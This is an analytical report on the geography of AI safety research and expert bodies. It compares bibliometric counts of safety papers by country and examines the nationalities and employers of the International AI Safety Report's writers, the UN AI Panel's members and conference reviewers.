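The article counts make it hard to believe that the American share halved in two years, as it seems to have done. A 30% share of the earlier edition's 45,000 articles is about 13,500, while the next edition has only 11,829 American articles. That edition drops 2018 and adds 2024, a much bigger year for safety research, so the number should have risen. ETO's records probably now lack a country for more articles, as Stanford HAI's do. ETO may also have changed which articles it classifies as safety research.

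The ten leading countries account for at most 57% of the articles in the latest edition, so many articles either have no country listed or come from outside the top ten. China's actual share may therefore have risen even though its recorded share stayed at 12%. The ratio of Chinese to American safety articles, which is less sensitive to missing countries, rose from 30 per 100 in the first edition to 40 in the second and 57 in the third.

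### What each study counts as safety research

No journal or database category defines which papers count as AI safety research, so ETO wrote its own definition, "research focused on ensuring that AI systems effectively perform their intended functions" with few harmful side effects in real use. Staff at its parent organisation, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, labelled a set of articles by hand. They then wrote simple rules, based on keywords, for example, and kept those that were right at least 74% of the time. The rules labelled a larger set automatically. ETO trained a classifier on that larger set and ran it on every English-language AI article in its database.

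This definition is deliberately broad. It covers alignment, monitoring and testing, as well as explainability (making a system's outputs understandable to people), robustness to unusual or hostile inputs, bias, and methods for building a particular idea of fairness into a system. ETO named data poisoning, algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning, gender bias and the detection of unfamiliar inputs among the most prominent clusters of safety research, but did not name alignment. Under this definition, an article on explaining the outputs of a crop-disease classifier could count as safety research.

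In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, which left 11,831 papers. On 225 papers that they had labelled by hand, the keywords caught 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but wrongly flagged 41% of unrelated papers as safety and 56% as ethics. A language model then screened the 11,831 papers and kept 6,442. Two people checked 120 of its decisions and agreed with more than 90% of them.

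Of the 6,442 papers, 2,874 matched only safety terms, 2,959 matched only ethics terms and 609 matched both. Counting ethics, which includes fairness, as part of safety would more than double the safety-only figure, to 6,442. The safety-only figure already includes some explainability papers, because explainability is on Roytburg and Miller's list of safety terms.

Silva (2026) defines safety research more narrowly in *Whose Safety?*, written with Serena Oduro of the Data & Society Research Institute. The study uses a language model to assign each of 69,290 conference papers to one class based on its title and abstract: safety, ethics, reliability and explainability, or general machine learning. Safety covers aligning, interpreting and securing highly capable systems, while explaining or strengthening a narrow system counts as reliability and explainability. The study finds 2,182 safety papers,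 and their share of all papers rises from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025.

| Study | Safety papers | How it selects them | Fairness | Explainability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | About 55,500 | Classifier trained on staff labels | Included, if applied | Included |
| Roytburg and Miller | 2,874 | Keywords, then a language model | Separate, as ethics | Included |
| Silva | 2,182 | Language model reads title and abstract | Separate, as ethics | Included only for highly capable systems |
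| Azmi and colleagues | 608 | Search for two phrases | Only if a phrase appears | Only if a phrase appears |

The totals differ mainly because ETO covers all kinds of publication, while the two conference studies cover 12 and 10 venues. Which countries appear depends more on the studies' definitions. Only 11% of Silva's safety papers mention harm that affects society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. A researcher in Nairobi who studies how a lending system treats its customers would probably count under ethics. In Silva's data, leaving out three ethics conferences that publish 2.5% of all the papers would remove 55% of the papers focused on race.

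Neither conference study reports authors' countries. Roytburg and Miller map who writes with whom and find that more than 80% of collaborations stay within safety or within ethics. Their analysis leaves out authors with only one paper, who make up 78% of the 20,690 authors. This is reasonable for studying networks, but a count by country would have to include them, since a country new to the field will have mostly first-time authors.

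### Papers that use the phrase "AI safety"

Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025), in *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, searched Scopus for documents with "AI safety" or "safe AI" in the title, abstract or keywords. They analysed 608 documents published between 1995 and June 2025, which they call the "most cited" publications. The set is probably everything the search found rather than a selection, since the documents average only 6.5 citations and a fifth of them date from 2025.

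| Country or region | Documents | Share of the 608 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 227 | 37.3% |
| United Kingdom | 115 | 18.9% |
| Germany | 55 | 9.0% |
| China | 49 | 8.1% |
| India | 27 | 4.4% |
| Singapore | 17 | 2.8% |
| Hong Kong | 11 | 1.8% |
| Africa | About 12 | About 2% |
| Latin America | About 6 | About 1% |

The Global South entries add up to about 20% with China and Hong Kong and about 10% without them. Full counting inflates these sums, but they omit Asian and Middle Eastern countries outside Azmi and colleagues' top 20. The continental figures are approximate. Azmi and colleagues call Southeast Asia's contribution negligible, although Singapore has more documents than Italy or Japan.

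The United Kingdom has 19% of the documents found by the phrase search and 4% of ETO's articles, probably because "AI safety" is the name that a largely British and American research community gives its own work. ETO would count a Chinese paper on defending a model against hostile inputs, but the phrase search would find it only if its authors used the phrase.

There are so few documents that one author can have as many as a country. The most prolific author, Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville, has 25, nearly as many as India and about twice as many as all of Africa.

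Azmi and colleagues conclude that African and Latin American countries are severely under-represented, which is clearly true relative to their populations. However, sub-Saharan Africa accounts for 0.8% of all AI publications in Stanford HAI's count, and Latin America and the Caribbean for 1.2%. By this measure, the two regions are at least roughly as visible in work labelled AI safety as in AI research generally, although 12 and six documents are too few to show small differences.

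Lists of leading institutions are shorter and more exclusive than lists of countries. An entry in the table below counts as Global South if UNCTAD classes its country as a developing economy.

| List | Entries | Global South, with China | Global South, without China |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO, organisations with the most safety articles | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| ETO, organisations with the most highly cited safety articles | 10 | 3 | 1 |
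| ETO, companies with the most safety articles | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Azmi and colleagues, institutions | 20 | 2 | 1 |

The only Global South institution outside China on the lists is Singapore's Nanyang Technological University, which is on two of them. No institution in a lower-income country is on any list. India's 2,327 articles must therefore come from many institutions, each with fewer articles than Microsoft, which is last on ETO's list of organisations with 326.

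### Authors in fairness research

The geography of AI fairness research, which studies discrimination by AI systems, is better documented than that of alignment research. Lenders and Oloo classed the 1,570 papers in their sample by whether the first author worked in the Global North or South, using UNCTAD's list. In earlier years, about 5% of first authors were in the South. For 2023 they report "an almost 20% uptick", which most likely means the share reached almost 20%.

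Lenders and Oloo count China as South and give no figure without it. Their description of the list puts Japan and Israel in the North but does not mention South Korea, so they may also have counted South Korean authors as South. Either China or South Korea could account for much of the rise.

*Whose fairness?* (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) gives separate figures for the main countries in 692 papers on AI bias. Most of the team works at a research centre in Nepal. They searched several databases, followed citations from the papers they found, and checked relevance by hand.

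| Country | Papers with any author there | Share | Papers with first author there | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 389 | 56.2% | 337 | 48.7% |
| United Kingdom | 79 | 11.4% | 47 | 6.8% |
| China | 60 | 8.7% | 51 | 7.4% |
| Germany | 60 | 8.7% | 39 | 5.6% |
| India | 25 | 3.6% | 20 | 2.9% |

China and India together have 10.3% of first authors, and India alone has 2.9%. First authors came from 52 countries. Excluding the five in the table and Italy, 46 countries share 180 papers, or about four each. Following citations tends to lead to well-known papers, so this method may miss some work from smaller research communities.

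China's share depends heavily on the topic. Its researchers led about 26 of the 151 papers on language models and language processing, but only about four of the 319 on general fairness methods, where Americans led 58%. Shrestha and colleagues argue that this matters because researchers in health or recommender systems borrow definitions and tests from the general work. They also cite Alberto and colleagues, who found that 82.2% of authors in research on fairness in health AI were from high-income countries.

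These figures help to show what happens when a database counts fairness as safety. All four counts below use full counting.

| Count | Chinese papers per 100 American | Indian papers per 100 American |
|---|---|---|
| ETO, all safety articles | 57 | 20 |
| ETO, most-cited tenth | 56 | 6 |
| Azmi and colleagues, "AI safety" by name | 22 | 12 |
| Shrestha and colleagues, fairness and bias | 15 | 6 |

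The United States produces a larger share of fairness research than of ETO's safety research as a whole, so removing fairness would raise the Chinese and Indian shares. If fairness makes up a quarter of the American articles in ETO's count and the ratios from Shrestha and colleagues apply, the remaining articles would include about 71 Chinese and 24 Indian papers for every 100 American ones. This agrees with Tint's finding that prominent authors in fairness topics include fewer people working in Asia than those in technical topics.

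Removing explainability and robustness would probably have the opposite effect, lowering the shares of China and India. Both countries do much better in ETO's count than in either of the narrower ones, so many of their articles must be on technical topics that use neither the phrase "AI safety" nor the vocabulary of fairness. ETO does not publish country figures by topic, and part of the difference may come from its wider range of journals. Still, a low Chinese share in a narrow count of AI safety is weak evidence that few Chinese researchers work on making AI systems reliable.

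### Alignment and evaluation research

Azmi and colleagues write that voices from the regions most affected by AI "remain almost absent" from debates about its safety. People often say that institutions in developing countries are also almost absent from alignment and evaluation, the two kinds of safety research that governments most often want advice on. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers or users intend. Evaluation researchers build or run tests of what AI systems can do and what harm they may cause.

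No study described here counts alignment or evaluation authors by country. ETO reports countries but does not separate alignment or evaluation from the rest of safety research. The studies by Silva and by Roytburg and Miller separate the topics but do not report countries. No count by country appears to have been published for safety workshops or for the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), a newer meeting that covers both safety and ethics.

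A rough estimate is possible for the main conferences. If researchers in lower-income countries write about safety as often as everyone else, their safety credit is

expected safety credit = total credit × safety's share of all papers.

Lower-income countries were credited with the equivalent of 43.9 papers at NeurIPS 2025. Silva estimates that 6.4% of papers at ten conferences that year were about safety. If that share applied to lower-income countries, they would have had about 2.8 safety papers at NeurIPS. The same calculation gives 2.6 for ICML 2025 and 2.9 for ICLR 2026. Africa had two first authors at NeurIPS 2025, so it would be expected to lead 0.13 safety papers there, or about one every eight years at that rate.

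The claim is therefore very probably true of alignment research at these conferences, at least if China and Singapore are excluded. But it would be true even if African and South Asian researchers were as interested in alignment as Americans, because so few of their papers on any subject appear there. Showing that something specific to safety research keeps them out would require finding noticeably fewer than three papers a year at each conference. With numbers this small, that would take several years of data.

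China, by contrast, had 2,152 first authors at NeurIPS 2025, which would mean about 140 safety papers at the average rate. The actual number could be lower, since ETO notes that Chinese authors are less common in safety than in AI research overall. Even half of 140 would indicate a large research community, so the claim that "developing countries" publish little safety research is false if it includes China.

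Most of the data needed for a proper count of AI safety papers by country already exists. Silva lists 5,286 papers for NeurIPS 2025, the same number that Bakhtiarifard and colleagues list with their authors' countries. Matching the two lists by title would show how many safety papers came from each country at three conferences, except for the fifth of NeurIPS papers whose country is unresolved. For the wider literature, ETO's documentation describes an open dataset that marks which works in OpenAlex are probably about AI safety. Combining it with OpenAlex's affiliations would allow a count for every country, including those outside the top ten, but the count would be limited by ETO's broad definition of AI safety and OpenAlex's missing addresses.

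Evaluation research is harder to assess, because most reviews record the language of a test and not where its authors work. *SafetyPrompts* (2024), a systematic review of open datasets for testing and improving the safety of language models, finds that most come from academia and that there is a clear lack of non-English datasets. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (2026) reports that developers often design safety filters in English and check them on widely used languages, while many people in the Global South write in less-resourced languages or mix two in a sentence, such as Hindi and English.

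A test's language is a poor guide to where its authors are based. A team in Seattle can write a test in Swahili, and Indian researchers usually publish in English. The lack of non-English tests suggests that few teams with the necessary language skills build them, but a count of authors might show that researchers in India contribute to many of the English tests.

Some local tests exist. Researchers at the Federal University of Goiás in Brazil built MiJaBench, which checks in English and Portuguese whether models refuse harmful requests about different minority groups equally often. Shrestha and colleagues report, citing their own earlier work, that language models can show biases in a Nepali setting that tests developed elsewhere may not capture. Okolo (2025), in *A new writing series*, lists tests for African languages, Arabic, Indonesian languages and culture, Quechua and Haitian Creole.

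Most of the tests on Okolo's list measure abilities, such as mathematical reasoning, rather than harm. They are evaluation research in the broad sense, but a count limited to tests for dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, would exclude them. The Global South's share of evaluation research will therefore depend on the definition at least as much as its share of safety research does.

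### Safety groups by region

Researchers can be active in a field before they publish much in it, so a list of organisations usefully supplements paper counts. Okolo's article introduces a series of commentaries from the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, on how countries outside the West see AI safety. Her "Global Majority" includes Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, the Middle East, Oceania and most of Asia, but not East Asia and therefore not China.

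The table lists every non-governmental group that Okolo names as working on AI safety in these regions, plus government safety institutes. It excludes companies and national AI strategies.

| Region | Organisation | Main activities |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | ILINA Program | Seminars and fellowships for early-career researchers |
| Africa | AI Safety Cape Town | Research, fellowships, workshops |
| Southeast Asia | AI Safety Asia | Policy research, training for civil servants |
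| Latin America | impactRIO (Brazil) | Research, courses, events |
| Latin America | AI Safety Colombia | Research, courses, events |
| South Asia | India's AI Safety Institute | Government institute, launched in January 2025 |

In her February 2025 article, Okolo gives examples rather than a full inventory. She omits, for instance, the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub, whose members have published on overseeing AI systems and monitoring their written reasoning. She names no group in the Caribbean or the Pacific island countries, and describes efforts to coordinate AI safety there as nascent.

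Most of these groups train people as well as doing research, so their effect on publication counts may take years to appear. The counts may also miss papers the groups do produce. The Buenos Aires hub publishes mainly through workshops, preprints and hackathons, where teams work on a research problem for a few days. Roytburg and Miller exclude preprints, and Silva excludes both preprints and workshop papers. ETO should include preprints and workshop papers that have a database record, but it credits a country only if the record lists the authors' affiliations.

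Research can also be excluded because of its subject. Okolo writes that most African initiatives on AI safety focus on governance, through national strategies in countries such as Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. ETO's classifier is less likely to count public policy research as AI safety research, and its rules normally exclude research agendas, theoretical work on what fairness means, and most studies of how people produce training data. The rules also exclude bibliometric analyses, so the studies by Azmi and colleagues in Malaysia, Shrestha and colleagues in Nepal, and Silva in Brazil would not count, although all three are about the field and have lead authors in the Global South.

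Okolo also puts African researchers' share of publications at AI conferences below 0.05%. This fits the NeurIPS 2025 count, in which two of the 5,761 first authors with a known country worked in Africa. Counting every paper with an African affiliation gives a higher share, about 0.16% at NeurIPS 2020.

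## Who writes and reviews international AI risk assessments

No writer of this year's *International AI Safety Report* lists an African institution as an affiliation, yet eight of the 40 members of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI are African nationals. The two groups are recruited in different ways and do different jobs. A fair count has to distinguish writers from reviewers, and nationality from the employer's country.

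### Writers and reviewers of the International AI Safety Report

Governments asked for this series at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February. The chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, has ultimate responsibility for the text. The 33 people who draft it under him are two lead writers, three chapter leads, four core writers and a writing group of 24. They and Bengio share full discretion over the content.

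Outside specialists comment on early drafts, and the writers then send a consolidated draft for comment to three groups: the Expert Advisory Panel, whose members are nominated by governments and international organisations; Senior Advisers, who are prominent researchers; and representatives from companies and civil society. The writers adopt feedback "where appropriate", and the Expert Advisory Panel gives only technical feedback. Kenya's nominee can point out a missing study from Nairobi, but the writers decide whether to include it.

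The table assigns each institution to the country of its headquarters. "Global South" follows UNCTAD's list, and "lower-income" follows the World Bank's income groups for fiscal 2026, which applied when the report came out.

| Role | Number | Drafts the text | Global South, with China | Global South, without China | Lower-income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 1 | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Writers | 33 | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
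| Senior Advisers | 24 | No | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Countries nominating to the Expert Advisory Panel | 29 | No | 14 | 13 | 5 |
| Companies and civil society organisations | 48 | No | At least 8 | At least 8 | At least 6 |

Eleven of the writers work for American institutions and eleven for British ones. Canada, France and Germany have two each and the Netherlands has one. The only writer at a Global South institution is Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. Three writers' countries are unresolved, because two list themselves as independent and one works for Telic Research, which is hard to assign to a country. Bengio and colleagues do not give the writers' nationalities.

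Publication records alone would not have produced this list. If the 33 places had followed ETO's count of safety articles for 2019 to 2024, American institutions would have had about seven writers, Chinese ones four, and British and Indian ones between one and two each. The United Kingdom exceeds its expected number by far the most. Nine of the 14 secretariat staff work at the British government's AI Security Institute, and the other five work at Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal. British researchers are also prominent in work labelled "AI safety".

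India's absence is weaker evidence of underrepresentation than China's single writer. A random draw of 33 people from a pool that is 4% Indian would include nobody from India about one time in four. The same draw would still include at most one person from China about one time in twelve.

The Senior Advisers are slightly more spread out geographically. Teresa Ludermir works at the Federal University of Pernambuco in Brazil, Alvaro Soto at the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Eleven of the other 20 work for American organisations. None of the 24 lists an institution in a lower-income country.

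Lower-income countries first appear among the governments that nominate reviewers. Of the 29 nominating countries, 11 are not high-income. When the report came out, five of these were in the lower-income group (India, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda) and six were in the upper-middle-income group (Brazil, China, Indonesia, Mexico, Türkiye and Ukraine). The Philippines has since moved up, leaving four lower-income countries on the list.

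A nomination identifies the government that chose a reviewer, who may work elsewhere. The United States has no nominee, although a third of the writers work for American institutions, while Rwanda has a nominee but no writer. The European Union, the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and the United Nations also nominate people, so six EU members have their own nominee as well as a share in the EU's. The African Union has no nominee.

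Of the 30 civil society organisations and 18 companies that commented, at least six have their headquarters in lower-income countries. The African Centre for Technology Studies and the company Qhala are in Kenya, the Certa Foundation and the company Digital Umuganda are in Rwanda, and Digital Futures Lab and the industry association NASSCOM are in India. All three countries also have nominees on the Expert Advisory Panel, so the organisers may have found these reviewers through the nominees or their governments. None of the 18 companies is Chinese, although Chinese companies build many of the most capable models.

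Bengio and colleagues also thank 71 informal reviewers by name but do not list their institutions. These reviewers are probably the specialists who read the early drafts, when topics are still easy to add or drop. Organisations that see the consolidated draft can correct paragraphs but have less chance of changing what a chapter is about. Looking up where the 71 reviewers work would therefore be more informative than another count of the Expert Advisory Panel.

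### What changed from the 2025 edition

The first edition, published in January 2025, also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. This year's edition focuses on "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons or loss of human control over a system. It still has chapters on jobs and human autonomy. Bengio and colleagues explain that the narrower scope complements broader assessments, including the UN panel's.

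The narrower scope probably makes it harder for researchers in lower-income countries to contribute. Someone in Dhaka can study how a lending algorithm treats borrowers there, but usually can't run tests on an unreleased model in California. In a foreword to the report, India's minister for electronics and information technology, Ashwini Vaishnaw, writes that for India and the Global South AI safety is closely tied to inclusion and institutional readiness. Much of that now falls outside the report's scope.

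The old scope alone would not have brought in many more authors, though, because American institutions dominate fairness research even more than safety research.

### How the United Nations chose its Panel

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. An open call ran from 25 September to 31 October and drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel. According to CADE's *Launch of open call for Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, the call covered core AI subjects, including safety; uses of AI in areas such as health and climate; and related work on ethics, governance and risk assessment.

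According to the United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*, three UN bodies reviewed the candidates for the AI panel: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and UNESCO. They looked first for outstanding expertise, though the published criteria do not require a publication record. They then considered disciplinary breadth, gender, geography, the mix of developing and developed countries, and government nominations. No more than two members could share a nationality.

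The Secretary-General proposed 40 names on 4 February 2026, and the General Assembly appointed them to three-year terms eight days later. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that 117 countries voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegation called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, while Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, asked for the fair inclusion of developing countries in AI governance. Ukraine supported the initiative but was worried about a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia. Members serve in a personal capacity, and two of them are US nationals.

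About one applicant in 65 got a place on the Panel. The 40 members have 37 nationalities, so more than 100 of the countries that produced applicants have no member. Bangladesh and Indonesia are among them if anyone there applied. The UN gives only the total number of applications, not the number from each country, so we can't tell whether a country has no member because few people applied or because the reviewers preferred others. Counts of accepted conference papers likewise don't show whether a country has few papers because few were submitted or because many were rejected.

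### Members by nationality

The table uses the nationalities listed in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) and the World Bank's classifications at the time of the appointments. It groups Russia with Europe, and Türkiye, Iran and Israel with the Middle East.

| Region | Members | Lower-income | Upper-middle | High income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
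| Europe | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Africa | 8 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| East, South-East and South Asia | 8 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Middle East | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| North America | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Oceania | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 40 | 9 | 8 | 23 |

By UNCTAD's list, 21 of the panel's 40 members are nationals of Global South countries, or 19 without China's two. Excluding China changes this count little, unlike the others, because the panel allows at most two members per nationality. If seats had been allocated in proportion to first authorship at NeurIPS 2025, China would have had about 15, the United States 13 and Africa none.

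The limit is also the same for very unequal countries. India has one member, and so does Saint Kitts and Nevis, a high-income Caribbean state with roughly 50,000 people. Half of the Middle Eastern members and half of the Latin American and Caribbean members come from high-income countries. The Panel can therefore have a Global South majority while poorer countries hold a modest share of seats, with nine members, or eight now that the Philippines has moved to a higher income group.

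### Members by institution

Tegawendé Bissyandé appears on the Panel's list under Burkina Faso, a low-income country. He is a professor at the University of Luxembourg and the founding coordinator of CITADEL, an AI research centre in Burkina Faso, according to AI4D (2026), a network of African AI laboratories. Whether Burkina Faso has a member on the Panel depends on the counting method. Counting by nationality assigns Bissyandé to Burkina Faso, counting by main employer assigns him to Luxembourg, and a fractional count that uses both posts assigns half to each country.

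He would probably reject the choice. In a statement on his appointment, he described himself as anchored in both a leading European institution and AI development in West Africa, and he promised to press for assessments that take account of life in developing countries. His nationality is relevant to that commitment, but it would not show that his salary and most of his research facilities are probably in Luxembourg.

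He is not an exception. Press and institutional announcements give an affiliation for seven of the nine members from lower-income countries.

| Member | Nationality on the UN list | Affiliation | In a lower-income country by affiliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joyce Nakatumba Nabende | Uganda | Makerere University, Uganda | Yes |
| Balaraman Ravindran | India | Indian Institute of Technology Madras | Yes |
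| Maria Ressa | Philippines | Rappler, a news site in the Philippines | Yes |
| Tegawendé Bissyandé | Burkina Faso | University of Luxembourg; CITADEL | By one of his two posts |
| Girmaw Abebe Tadesse | Ethiopia | Microsoft | Depends on where his laboratory is |
| Rita Orji | Nigeria | Dalhousie University, Canada | No |
| Mennatallah El-Assady | Egypt | ELLIS, a European research network | Probably not |

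IDRC, Canada's development research agency, counts Orji as one of two Canadians on the Panel, along with Bengio. If the United Nations had done the same, Canada would have filled its quota and Nigeria would have had no member. CTV News describes Tadesse as a principal research scientist at a Microsoft laboratory, so counting members by their employer's headquarters would make him American.

The table below extends the comparison to the whole Panel and lists Bissyandé under Luxembourg. The higher institutional figures assume that every member whose employer is not given in the announcements works in their home country, and that no member from outside a group works in it.

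| Group | By nationality | By institution |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-income countries | 9 | 3 to 6 |
| Africa | 8 | 2 to 5 |
| Global South, with China | 21 | At most 18 |
| Global South, without China | 19 | At most 16 |

Even the low end of these ranges is higher than the figure for the writing team of the *International AI Safety Report*, which has no one at an institution in a lower-income country. However, the likely Global South majority disappears when members are counted by the country of their employer. The United Nations describes the limit of two as a limit on nationality, so several members can still work in the same country.

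Classifying members by employer instead of nationality also moves some from one rich country to another, which changes the list but not these totals. UNRIC's *Anna Korhonen appointed for UN panel on Artificial Intelligence* notes that Korhonen, a Finn, directs a centre at the University of Cambridge. Joëlle Barral, a French national, works for Google DeepMind. Tuka Alhanai of the United Arab Emirates works at New York University's Abu Dhabi campus, according to MENA TECH's *UAE expert named to UN’s first independent global scientific panel on AI*, so a strict headquarters rule would count her under the United States.

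Three of the eight African nationals, Bissyandé, Nabende and Vukosi Marivate of South Africa, lead laboratories in the AI4D network. This is some evidence that funding laboratories over several years produces researchers whom an international body will appoint. It may also mean that selectors find African experts most easily through networks they already know, in which case capable researchers outside those networks are less likely to be appointed.

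### Who produced the Panel's first report

The Panel first met on 3 March 2026 and chose Bengio and Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as its co-chairs. IISD, a policy institute that follows UN negotiations, reports that the Panel presented its findings to governments four months later, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. The United Nations had announced an annual report for that meeting, but the Panel called its findings preliminary. By then its members had met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. According to Mila, the next annual report will inform the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

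All 40 members are authors, and the text represents their broad consensus, though nobody has to endorse every point. Shared authorship gives members from lower-income countries a formal equality that the Expert Advisory Panel lacks. But members do not sign individual chapters, so outsiders can't tell whether the member from Uganda, for example, wrote three pages or commented on a draft. Bengio and colleagues make that distinction clear for their own contributors.

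The United Nations also lists as contributors three staff members of the United Nations University, who helped with editing and drafting and reported to the Panel on matters of substance. Nine rapporteurs came from UN bodies: three from UNESCO, two each from the ITU and the human rights office, and one each from the industrial development organisation and the peace operations department. The list does not include a description of the rapporteurs' work. The governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, an American foundation, provided money or other support.

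The list includes no outside reviewers. The Panel calls its text a foundation for wider consultation with external experts, so consultation beyond the UN system seems to come mostly after publication. A researcher in Ghana who was not a member therefore had no listed way to comment on this first report, whereas two Kenyan and two Rwandan organisations commented on the *International AI Safety Report* before publication. The difference should shrink if the Panel consults widely before next May.

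### What the Panel reports about evidence from developing countries

The Panel acknowledges that its evidence is lopsided because research on the impacts of AI concentrates on high-income, English-language settings, and economic studies focus on advanced economies, large firms and formal jobs. It warns that policy built on these studies may not suit the places "where two thirds of the world's workers live".

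One of the Panel's examples shows the risk of extrapolating between countries. In the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. If two rich countries with good statistics differ this much, neither is a reliable guide to Nigeria, where most people work informally. The Panel adds that in Latin America, exposure to generative AI is concentrated among urban, educated people in formal jobs.

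The Panel reports that models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little machine-readable text, and that safeguards may not fit local patterns of misuse, such as a scam that uses mobile money in an East African language. It describes a test of machine translation into Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. The system turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides", an error that a safety test in English would have missed.

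Developing countries appear in the evidence mostly where the Panel discusses uses of AI and harms to ordinary users. It cites a screening programme for diabetic eye disease that has reached more than 600,000 people in India, clinical support tools in Rwanda and Kenya, and an experiment on AI tutoring with nearly 1,000 secondary school students in Türkiye. It reports an estimate that people have used AI to make sexualised images of 1.2 million children in 11 Global South countries. Its evidence on deception, loss of control and cyberattacks comes largely from tests of the most advanced models. The Panel notes that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess those models.

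A section on evidence gaps lists seven areas in which the Panel cannot yet draw confident conclusions: productivity, labour markets, chemical and biological misuse, the environment, the supply chain, the effectiveness of governance, and effects on individuals and societies. The list does not include the shortage of research from developing countries, though the supply chain entry comes closest, since it covers mining, data annotation and hardware disposal across countries. The Panel does not name the shortage as a subject for future thematic briefs either. The Panel may regard the problem as part of all seven areas, but a government that reads only that section would not learn about it.

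### The Panel's sources

The Panel does not count its 386 references by the country of their authors, and it gives neither a figure nor a citation for its statement that the evidence on impacts comes mostly from high-income settings. It does give other figures by country. It reports that institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China 35 and those in the rest of the world 13, and that 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters is in the United States. It also reports that 88% of leading AI researchers are men.

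Anyone could do the count with the methods described earlier, though the list needs cleaning first. The study of Tigrinya translation appears three times under different numbers, and two entries point to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Many other entries are web pages by companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which often list no affiliations. The researcher would have to assign these by company headquarters or leave them unresolved. It is harder to decide whether to classify a source by where its authors work or by the place it studies. A paper on African languages by a team in Abu Dhabi would count toward Africa only under the second rule.

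Alhanai, the Panel member from the United Arab Emirates, is the lead author of a cited paper on improving language models for African languages that have little digital text. Korhonen co-wrote the paper behind the Panel's estimate that more than 1,000 languages have the foundations for inclusion in AI systems. Experts naturally cite work they know, and both papers are relevant. These citations suggest that the choice of members affects which evidence reaches governments, although the Panel might have found the papers anyway.

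The two assessments are also connected, despite their different memberships. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the Panel, and Ludermir and the German researcher Bernhard Schölkopf are Senior Advisers to the report and members of the Panel. The Panel cites the report at several points, including for the "evidence dilemma", the idea that policymakers must act before the evidence is complete or risk acting too late. In those passages, the Panel, which has nine members from lower-income countries, relies on a synthesis whose writers list no institution in any of those countries.

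## How large the pool of eligible experts is

The UN Panel and the *International AI Safety Report* weighed geography differently, but each could choose only from the people who met its criteria. The eligible pool in lower-income countries may be a few dozen people or many thousands, depending on the criteria.

### How authors become reviewers

Publishing leads to influence in steps. Conference organisers look for reviewers among people who have published at their conference or a similar one. Experienced reviewers can become area chairs, who oversee the reviewers of several papers and recommend which to accept. Governments that need a specialist tend to hear of these people first. A country with few authors therefore has fewer people at every later step, even if nobody discriminates against them. The last step is the least certain, since an assessment body can also choose people who have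 published nothing.

ICML has written rules for the first two steps. Reviewers for its 2026 conference needed the research experience of a second-year graduate student and at least two peer-reviewed papers as a primary author at related venues. ICML lists 15 examples of these venues, including NeurIPS and ACL, and lets reviewers decide what "primary author" means. Area chairs needed the seniority of an assistant professor, substantial reviewing experience and knowledge of several areas of machine learning.

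Many doctoral students meet the standard for reviewers, but a two-paper rule still excludes a lot of people, probably most of all in countries new to the field.

Authors are also increasingly required to review. For 2026, ICML required authors to nominate a qualified reviewer with each paper, and anyone who submitted four or more papers had to serve in some role, with exceptions to both rules.

For its 2025 conference, NeurIPS let people nominate themselves as reviewers if they met several of five criteria: a doctorate, two recent first-author papers at listed venues, ten citations to first-author papers, repeated reviewing, or four peer-reviewed papers of any kind, including workshop papers. Someone with a doctorate and four workshop papers would meet two of these without having published at a main conference. *Soliciting self-nominations for area chairs for the NeurIPS 2026 position paper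 track* (Lu, Rügamer and Lazar) suggests a higher bar for area chairs of 8 to 10 peer-reviewed publications and at least two years of reviewing.

NeurIPS (2026) recruits ethics reviewers separately, through an open form. A specialist in law or public health may find this role easier to get than an ordinary reviewer's, but ethics reviewers cannot reject papers. They comment on papers that other reviewers have flagged.

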